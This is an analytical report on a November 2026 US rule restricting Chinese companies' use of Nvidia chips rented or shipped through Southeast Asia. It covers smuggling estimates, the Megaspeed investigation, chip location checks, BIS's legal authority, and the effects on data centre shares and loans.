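Permitted purchases could soon replace more of the rented capacity than Huawei can. Roughly 600,000 H200s, which are as fast as H100s, were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. They equal about 60% of IFP's estimate of rented chips, though IFP may already have counted some of them as legal imports. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 100,000 H200s would in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. With 280,000, DeepSeek would have matched Colossus 2, one of the largest American AI data centres, as it stood in March 2026.

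H200 shipments to China depend on Beijing as well as on Nvidia, which had stopped shipping the chip by mid-November. In July Beijing agreed to let companies buy some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", as analysts put it in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026). Restricting imports did less harm to Chinese companies while they had Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The November rule makes the restrictions more harmful, and Beijing may respond by letting in more H200s, which would undo part of the rule's effect and benefit Nvidia.

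Chinese companies also buy Nvidia's workstation cards, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, which are weak enough to fall outside the controls. China Money Network reports orders for more than two million of a new model, the RTX Pro 5500, for delivery after 2026. These cards suit simpler work, and Chinese regulators have questioned whether companies need them. Downing wrote in early November that both the permitted cards and foreign rentals were running short.

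Moving the rentals to another country will not help China much, because the remote access control applies everywhere outside the United States. About a third of China's overseas rental demand is already outside Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero notes that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be affected. A company that stays below the limit at every site could rent at most 757 H100s from each, so it would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres to rent a million chips.

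Days before the rule came out, Chinese companies were asking foreign operators about reserving capacity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). But a contract alone does not exempt a data centre from the rule. A data centre that was not yet serving the customer when the rule came out does not even get the 90 days that BIS allows for existing services.

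The remaining legal alternative is to rent in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment researchers think Chinese companies probably do this already, though they found much less evidence of it than for Southeast Asia. BIS has few tools to stop it, but a large move to American data centres would be hard to hide, and Congress could ban this too.

### How far Chinese AI would fall behind

Chinese models are close behind American ones, despite a large difference in computing power. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November that American companies lead by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times China's computing power. According to ServerNews, IFP estimates that the United States has 16 times China's computing power for training but leads by only 6.5 months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several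 months or more" and attributes it to China's shortages of money as well as chips.

These figures suggest that a developer can do a lot with fewer chips. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told the House select committee on the CCP in April that limited computing power is one reason Chinese companies work so hard on efficiency. IFP also credits distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Better algorithms, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent progress, also reach China through published research.

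IFP's forecast allows a rough calculation of the delay. Without any rented chips, China would have 8.8 − 2.8 = 6 million H100s at the end of 2027. On the earlier trend, it would have passed 6 million around the end of May, so the loss sets its total computing power back by about seven months. Better methods would shorten the delay in what its models can do. If they double what developers get out of each chip every year, effective computing power grows almost fourfold a year instead of almost twofold, and developers make up the loss in a little over three months.

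For the most advanced models the delay would probably be longer, because companies rent mainly the fastest chips and use many of them for training. If half of a developer's training capacity is abroad, losing it would delay the developer by about six months with the same improvement in methods, or about a year if methods do not improve. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so a shortage may slow that improvement. All these figures assume that BIS refuses every licence and that Chinese companies find no substitute, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

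The companies' own warnings fall within this range. According to 정, Moonshot thinks that without foreign computing power, the time between its major models would grow from six months to more than a year. Zhipu, which had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, has run into difficulties. The rule was only a few days old and Nvidia was already restricting rentals, so the rule cannot be the only cause. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a gap of up to nine months and names an American crackdown on distillation as another cause. If Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the November rule contributed.

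Start-ups such as Moonshot have more to lose than ByteDance, which has a licence to buy H200s, an exemption for its recommender systems and the money to build its own data centres. The rule could therefore concentrate Chinese AI in a few large companies even if it delays the best Chinese model by only a few months.

The Carnegie researchers suggest that unregulated cloud access may also have been useful to Washington, because it let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing and threaten to cut off their service. Washington loses both abilities when Chinese developers leave and train their models on, say, Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

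## Whether chips leak through the five countries and whether the rule can stop it

The separate licence for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is meant to stop people from moving chips to China after delivery. BIS published no evidence about the individual countries, but researchers, journalists and prosecutors have documented considerable smuggling. Their findings support the claim that the risk is higher in Malaysia and Singapore. There is less evidence for Thailand and almost none for Indonesia and Brazil.

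### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined the results of two methods to produce the estimate.

One method starts from chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. The researchers listed the cases in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100s. They then adjusted for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

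smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled would be 564,000. A detection rate of 80% would lower it to about 176,000, and a rate of 10% would raise it to 1.4 million. Epoch AI's model gives a median of 530,000 by this method. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

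The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise. It multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had used a similar method to estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

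ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is also close to Epoch AI's. But the three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for the resale market and ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure for 2024. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, the other two estimates may be wrong in the same direction. Even so, smuggling is clearly large-scale. The low end of Epoch AI's range is almost 400 times the computing power that the remote access control allows at one data centre.

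### The evidence about the five countries

Trade statistics suggest that chips leak to China through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive the authorities outside China but the Chinese importer can declare the servers openly. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the largest American smuggling case, it would equal about 180,000 H100s.

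Legal trade could explain part of the gap. Customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their next known destination. If a Malaysian factory sends ordinary servers to China through a trader in Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The researchers therefore describe the data as consistent with smuggling, not as proof of it.

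Prosecutors have more specific evidence. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, describes two cases that began in California. Other details in the table come from Epoch AI and the prosecutors.

| Case | Countries on the route | Alleged size | What prosecutors have done |
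|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in the Los Angeles area | Singapore and Malaysia | About 1,600 H100s | US charges, August 2025 |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | Singapore and Malaysia | More than $300 million of servers | US indictment and arrest, October 2026 |
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | An unnamed Southeast Asian country | $2.5 billion of servers | US indictment, March 2026 |
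| Four people charged in Florida | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | US charges, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | No known link to the five | About 1,800 chips | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Three men in Singapore | Singapore and Malaysia | About $390 million of servers | Singapore fraud charges, February 2025 |

The guilty pleas in the Hao Global case are convictions, while the other entries describe accusations as they stood when prosecutors brought them. According to Epoch AI, the Supermicro indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth of the servers reached China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

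Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 for offences including fraud in buying servers, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The offences carry up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported on 13 November that Singapore had charged another executive over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. Malaysia, at an earlier stage, is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware to other countries.

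About 95% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases are in cases connected to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or the unnamed Southeast Asian country. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for most of these chips. Without Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, the share is still above 90%. But investigators find more cases where they look harder, and Singapore and Malaysia also import large numbers of chips for legitimate use. A proper test of BIS's "higher-than-normal" risk would compare the share of each country's chips that smugglers divert, but nobody has published those shares.

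The public evidence for Thailand is mainly the Florida case and a Thai company on the Entity List. Indonesia hardly appears in it. One blacklisted company has a name beginning with "PT", the usual form for an Indonesian company, but BIS lists it in Malaysia. BIS has named no case involving Brazil.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The November rule does not name the company, and Bureaucracy Times points out that BIS does not cite the case as the reason for the rule, despite the timing.

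Megaspeed grew out of the Chinese games company 7Road. It was called 7Road International until March 2023, when it was expanding into AI computing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026). It then became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion. Business Standard's *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026), a New York Times report, says that Megaspeed had bought more than $2 billion of Nvidia technology, which is consistent with the C4ADS figure.

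Investigators want to know where Megaspeed's chips went and who owned the company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 unaccounted for are worth about $1.7 billion and have the computing power of 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be newer Blackwell chips. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

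Who owns Megaspeed matters even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure, with owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers needed American licences to sell it advanced AI chips under the rules in force since 2023. Otherwise, they could sell to it without a licence until November 2026, as long as they did not know that the chips were going on to China.

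The Department of Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

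Accounts differ on whether the inquiry then slowed down. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, summarises press reports that it stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments issued their statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, and said the handover followed from the June inspection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more innocent explanation for a pause, that the Justice Department asked for it.

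Accounts of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed also differ. The Justice Department says Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, whereas Business Standard says the two were still doing business after the investigation became public that October. The difference is unexplained, but both could be right if Nvidia refused new orders and continued to deal with Megaspeed over equipment it already had.

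Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the servers had only passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. The police were investigating whether someone had then sent them elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026 the police concluded that there was too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they issued a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

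Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The company has opened an internal investigation of its chip exports (The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026) and has announced an audit of its inventory. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

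On 23 November BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say diversion had been proved. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to press reports. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips.

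Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from getting AI chips. BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS replied that its existing rules already give it authority over AI chips made abroad. That is a good answer for advanced AI chips, because the November rule kept this authority worldwide, but that authority may not cover the other foreign-made equipment that a data centre needs.

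### The changes at Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after telling the company about a personal relationship with Alice Huang that he had previously denied. The two are not related. American officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence, though Singapore says its investigation of her did not concern espionage.

Nvidia's chair said afterwards that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Days later it reinstated him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Announcing the decision on 23 November, Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board information and that the board was confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump had publicly supported Huang's return and intervened with the board. Commerce announced Megaspeed's listing a few hours after Nvidia's announcement.

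A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Nvidia has also created a board committee for national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. It is fair to ask whether Nvidia examined an important customer carefully enough, but the relationship does not show that the customer sent chips to China.

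### Following one shipment

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells 125 servers containing 1,000 H100s to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a Malaysian data centre operator, which rents all the chips to a cloud broker whose only customer is a company in Beijing. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15,800,000, so the data centre is above the limit and the seller needs both the five-country licence and the remote access licence.

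| Who has to check | What they have to find out | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The server maker | Who will receive the servers, and where | The distributor gives it a false buyer |
| The distributor | Who owns the operator, and who will use the chips | The owner on paper is acting for someone else |
| The operator | Each customer's ultimate parent and share of the computing power | The broker hides its own customer, or a customer changes owners |
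| BIS | Whether the application is true and complete | The documents agree with one another but are false |

The server maker is furthest from the company in Beijing and is least likely to find out about it. The broker knows most but never handles the chips, so perhaps nobody will ask it for a licence. If the broker lies, the other companies may all be innocent. A distributor can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the operator to identify final users and report new ones.

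ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar to enforce its existing policies. Under such rules, banks must already establish who owns an account before they open it. In January 2024 Commerce proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the proposal would not have covered the Malaysian operator in this example.

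Some checks are simple. The 125 servers need about 1.3 megawatts of electricity, so a buyer without that much power and cooling cannot be planning to run them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use the huge number of servers it bought. A licensing officer who asked for its electricity contract might have become suspicious before the servers shipped.

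Inspections can also fail. One broker's order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check whether the buyer had installed the equipment properly, yet Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants used non-working copies of servers to deceive auditors, so inspectors have to see the machines running.

### Would a licence have stopped Megaspeed?

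When Commerce became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, it had no general licence requirement with which to stop a seller from shipping chips to a Malaysian data centre. Under the November rule, sellers to the five countries have to apply for a licence first, and BIS can refuse because of doubts about the buyer's owners, without having to prove a crime. BIS could also make the licence conditional on regular counts of the chips, which would have revealed a shortfall sooner.

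But BIS might have approved the sales. Megaspeed had real data centres in Malaysia with tens of thousands of chips, so its applications could have looked convincing. A licence doesn't show what happens to a chip after delivery, so someone has to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on building controls into chips, argues that export controls in general rely on someone being able to verify how buyers use the chips and detect diversion, but don't provide the means to do so.

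The licence requirement should also hinder smugglers who ship from the United States. Until November, a declaration naming an ordinary Malaysian buyer was enough to make a shipment of H100s look legal. Customs officers can now stop such a shipment if it has no licence and no American-owned recipient, so smugglers have to describe the goods as something else, forge more documents or choose another country.

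But American ownership is not a reliable sign of honesty. Several of the alleged schemes began with companies in California, and the Hao Global convictions concern a Texas company. Someone planning a similar scheme now has a reason to set up an American-owned buyer in Malaysia, because the supplier only has to report the shipment. The reports will help BIS only if it checks that these buyers exist and still have their chips.

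### What BIS has the staff to check

BIS is small for this amount of work. In 2025 it had between 500 and 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed's reported Nvidia imports alone were worth almost 20 times the 2026 budget, which also has to pay for controls on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts.

Only about a dozen BIS export control officers were stationed abroad in 2025, and just one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers visit foreign buyers to check that they have the goods and are using them as promised. BIS carried out about 1,500 such checks worldwide in the 2023 financial year, for all kinds of controlled goods. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects several times a year would take up a large share of that capacity.

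BIS can get help from the host countries, as it did with the inspection of Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, but that case also shows the limits of cooperation. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that Megaspeed agreed to the inspection voluntarily, and that Singapore first learned of the American interest in the company that day, four months after opening its own investigation. Earlier contact could have let the two governments compare records before questioning anyone.

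Licensing will need staff as well. BIS handled about 38,000 applications in the 2023 financial year, taking an average of 38 days each. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck and that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. The November rule adds applications from most non-American buyers, large and small, in five countries. If BIS spends the same effort on a university's single server as on a company buying 10,000 chips, it will have less time for the riskier buyer. An exemption for small orders would help enforcement, provided BIS counted each buyer's repeated purchases together.

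### Chips that report their location

Investigators in the American cases had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. *5G CATS* (2026) observes that the chips "reported nothing" and proposes using 5G mobile networks to authorise chips. Other proposals would measure how quickly a chip responds to a message over the internet.

The measurement works because no signal can travel faster than light. In an optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends an H100 a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only this chip has. If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back:

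greatest possible distance = 5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a message from Singapore. A faster answer therefore shows that the chip has not gone to China, as long as nobody has copied its key. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network can delay a message even from the building next door. A disconnected chip will not answer at all, but if a thousand chips failed to answer, an inspector would know where to look.

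Nvidia has developed software of this kind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers could choose to install it, starting with Blackwell chips. Smugglers would not install it voluntarily, so it helps against smuggling mainly if the law or a licence requires it. Congress is considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act. BIS could also make location reports a condition of individual licences.

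The strongest objection to location checks is that foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to an American company. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions and argued that adding them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. A location check does not require a shutdown function, but buyers would have to trust that the chip has none.

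Location reports would have been very useful for finding the 50,000 chips missing from the count at Megaspeed, but not for identifying the broker's hidden customer in the shipment example.

### Whether the law gives BIS this power

BIS bases its controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. The act does not mention renting computing power, so BIS has applied the control to the chips instead.

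This approach has precedents. BIS has long required licences for otherwise ordinary goods if the seller knows they will help someone build missiles or chemical weapons. In October 2022 it introduced a similar control on chips for supercomputers in China. BIS has a strong case when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that the seller knows will serve a large Chinese customer, because the shipment is an actual export and the act allows controls based on how a buyer will use the goods.

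BIS's case is weaker when an operator takes on a Chinese customer after delivery. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, but a court would have to decide whether renting an H100 to a different company changes the chip's end use or end user. BIS can argue that serving a restricted customer is a new end use. The operator can answer that it still uses the chips to sell computing power, and that BIS treated such customers as buyers of a service in a 2009 letter.

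BIS has the least support when an operator has changed neither its chips nor its customers, which may be why it only threatens those operators with restrictions on future exports.

Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act because of this gap. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself. Opponents of the November rule can argue that Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. Supporters can reply that lawmakers often pass bills to remove doubt, and that the rule covers transactions in chips, which BIS could already regulate. A court would probably give little weight to a bill that has not become law and focus on the 2018 act.

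Recent Supreme Court decisions make the outcome less predictable. Since 2024, federal judges have had to interpret unclear laws without deferring to the agency that applies them. In February 2026 the Court also struck down Trump's emergency tariffs because the law he had used did not authorise them. The 2018 act gives BIS much clearer authority over chip exports than that law gave the president over tariffs, but BIS cannot count on a court accepting a broad reading of "transfer".

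A company would also find it hard to have a court decide the question, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS had acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution, or raise the issue in its defence if BIS tried to punish it. Foreign operators would have fewer constitutional arguments than American ones, and any company that needs BIS to approve its next shipment has a reason not to sue.

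No lawsuit against the rule had been widely reported by early December. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS directly, through trade associations or in public comments. The rule's first serious test may come after 17 February, if BIS acts against an operator that has kept serving its Chinese customers without a licence.

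## Who pays, and which way the five countries turn

No approval or refusal under the November rule had become public by early December, but investors and banks had already reacted. Shareholders sold data centre stocks as soon as Asian markets opened, and within ten days lenders were delaying loans to operators with Chinese customers.

### Shares, rents and deliveries

Asian markets had already closed when BIS issued the rule on 16 November, so investors there first reacted the next day. Latiff and Kok reported in Reuters' *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (2026) that YTL Power, a Malaysian partner of Nvidia, fell nearly 10% and its parent, YTL Corp, fell 8%. MN Holdings, a Malaysian utilities contractor, fell as much as 19.35% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Several Japanese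 and Taiwanese makers of cooling, power and circuit-board parts fell more than 5%.

Worries about how much companies were borrowing to pay for AI had already made investors wary of the data centre sector before the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Canada's La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026). Comparing YTL Power with the wider market helps to separate the rule's effect from those worries. Gibson reports that a broad index of Asian shares fell 1.5% after the rule, so YTL Power fell about eight percentage points more. This gap is only a rough measure of what investors expected the rule to cost the company, because the index also fell partly in response to the rule, and Jensen Huang's resignation five days earlier had already unsettled Nvidia's partners.

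Rents for chips have fallen too. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power. The hourly rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said Asian operators that had been selling to Chinese companies had spare capacity and were offering it to American and European customers. Some of the fall may have come before the rule, since Nvidia was already limiting such rentals in early November. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier.

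In Shenzhen, meanwhile, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market. An eight-chip server rented out abroad all year at $7.19 an hour per chip would earn about $504,000, so the top Shenzhen price equalled almost seven years of rent. One would expect this gap if the controls keep Chinese companies from getting the hardware.

Honest buyers may also be waiting. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* cites an industry source who said Nvidia had notified Dell and Supermicro of a temporary halt in server shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so an operator that lost its place in the queue could wait most of a year.

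### What the region had planned

Malaysia has approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($95 billion) of data centre investment since 2021, according to Latiff and Kok. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all the investment the country approved. Companies have not spent all the approved money.

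Thailand counted 42 data centres in February, with about 750 billion baht ($22.6 billion) of investment. This year it also approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht, more than all 42 combined. Thailand may therefore depend more on Chinese customers than its investment board implied by citing Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Figures for Johor are less reliable. Gibson's article, which carries deVere's press statement, puts the state's pipeline at more than 8,500 megawatts and Malaysia's share of the region's planned capacity at around 40%, but gives no source for either. The scale is at least plausible, since DayOne, a Singapore company and one of Johor's largest operators, has 962 megawatts in service and 1,328 under construction across its ten markets, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026).

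Some of the planned capacity would probably never have been built even without the rule, so blaming the rule for all the abandoned capacity would overstate the damage. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, accepting that they may pay a penalty for power they don't use. He thought up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule, but this is one anonymous opinion.

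### Rented buildings and borrowed money

According to Garcia Herrero, large cloud companies built 48% of live data centre capacity in the United States for themselves, but only 16% in Southeast Asia. The other 84% is colocation, in which an operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and tenants install servers or rent them from a cloud company. This suits a foreign tenant that wants capacity quickly without buying land or negotiating with the local power company.

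Microsoft or Google can pay for a data centre out of profits or by selling bonds, but most Southeast Asian developers cannot. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) explains that a developer signs a long lease with a large customer and borrows from a bank against the expected rent. The bank therefore relies on the tenant almost as much as on the developer.

Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) to Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) gives more than $49 billion over the same period, but for the whole Asia-Pacific region. That region includes big markets such as Japan and Australia, so the two counts are very unlikely to cover the same kinds of loan. They support a figure in the tens of billions, but don't confirm the exact amount.

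Southeast Asian banks are the largest known lenders, with 31% of the syndicated loans, ahead of European banks with 19% and Chinese banks with 12%. If these are shares by value, Southeast Asian banks lent about $15 billion. *DayOne secures $3.67bn financing to support Malaysia's AI buildout* (Cheng, 2026) lists three Singaporean, two Malaysian and two European lenders for one recent loan, which fits this pattern.

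Chinese banks lend more to the tenants. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance that was reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. ByteDance has to repay that loan whether or not it can get chips for the buildings, so these banks are safer than a bank that lent to ByteDance's landlord.

### When a Chinese tenant leaves

Garcia Herrero estimates that DayOne and its competitor Bridge Data Centres hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and that ByteDance is their main link to China. DayOne reports in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it has about 33% of the market in Singapore, Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. That figure makes her estimate believable but does not confirm it, because it covers a smaller area and counts capacity customers have booked.

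One customer, which press reports identify as ByteDance, provided 69% of DayOne's $512 million revenue in the first half of 2026. The two largest customers together provided 84.3%. Without its largest customer, DayOne would have had about $159 million in revenue. The company has arranged $7.2 billion of financing for its Malaysian business (DayOne, 2026). If it had borrowed the full amount at 6% a year, it would have owed $216 million in interest for the half-year, more than its remaining revenue, before paying for staff or electricity.

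This is an extreme case, because DayOne may not have drawn all the money, its new buildings will bring in more rent, and ByteDance can keep using exempt chips for TikTok's recommendations. Leases of this kind also often require a tenant to pay for space it has reserved. Who loses first therefore depends on the wording of the lease. ByteDance bears the loss if it must pay for empty halls, but if a change in the law lets it leave, DayOne loses the rent and its owners' shares lose value.

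The banks lose money only if the operator cannot pay and they cannot recover the loan from its assets. Another tenant can take over a building with a power connection. Chips are worse security, because they lose value quickly as newer models come out, and a lender that seized them in Malaysia might need an American licence to sell them.

DayOne had hoped to raise about $5 billion on the Nasdaq at a valuation of around $20 billion. It has since suspended the listing, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026).

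Bridge belongs to the American private equity firm Bain Capital, which is selling at least 40% of it. The Straits Times reported two days after the rule came out that Bain wanted a valuation of $5 billion, while some bidders were thinking of $4 billion. The rule may not explain the difference, because AsianInvestor's *News Hub* (2026) was already describing Bridge as a $4 billion company in August.

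Bridge may qualify for the exemption for American-owned buyers, although Garcia Herrero treats it as a China-linked operator that does not. If BIS regards Bain as Bridge's ultimate parent, sellers can ship chips to Bridge without the five-country licence, but they would still need the remote access licence if ByteDance used more than 12,000,000 TPP. Selling half of Bridge to La Caisse, the Canadian pension fund leading the bidding, could make the exemption harder to claim. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all of them, so other buyers will probably also have to ask whether the operator they are buying can still use the exemption.

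### The loans on hold

By 25 November, four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but no borrower had reported a cancellation, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Faisal names three of the borrowers. The fourth loan is probably the Thai one in the table, for which the source is CFi.CN, because adding it brings the total to $7.75 billion.

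| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some delayed their decision to make further checks |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | ByteDance | Five discussed pulling out |
| Digital Halo, an operator in Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined to take part |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | Not named | A private credit fund withdrew |

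Banks were becoming more careful before the rule. In September Barclays thought many banks were close to their limits on Asian data centre lending, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026). A week before the rule, *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026) named the quality of tenants' commitments as a decisive factor in financing. According to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), Citigroup and JPMorgan had already added a clause to Bridge's loan that makes the company responsible for following American export controls. The clause could let the banks declare a default if Bridge breaks those controls.

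The best evidence of the rule's own effect is how quickly other banks followed. On 18 November about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms. A week later Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks were reviewing their data centre clients. By 4 December lenders were increasingly asking for proof of an American licence before letting borrowers draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). General worries about AI spending had been around for months, so they do not explain such a sudden change.

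The demand for proof could trap small operators. A seller normally applies for a licence once it has an order, but the operator may need the loan to place the order. A large company can pay a deposit from its own funds while it waits.

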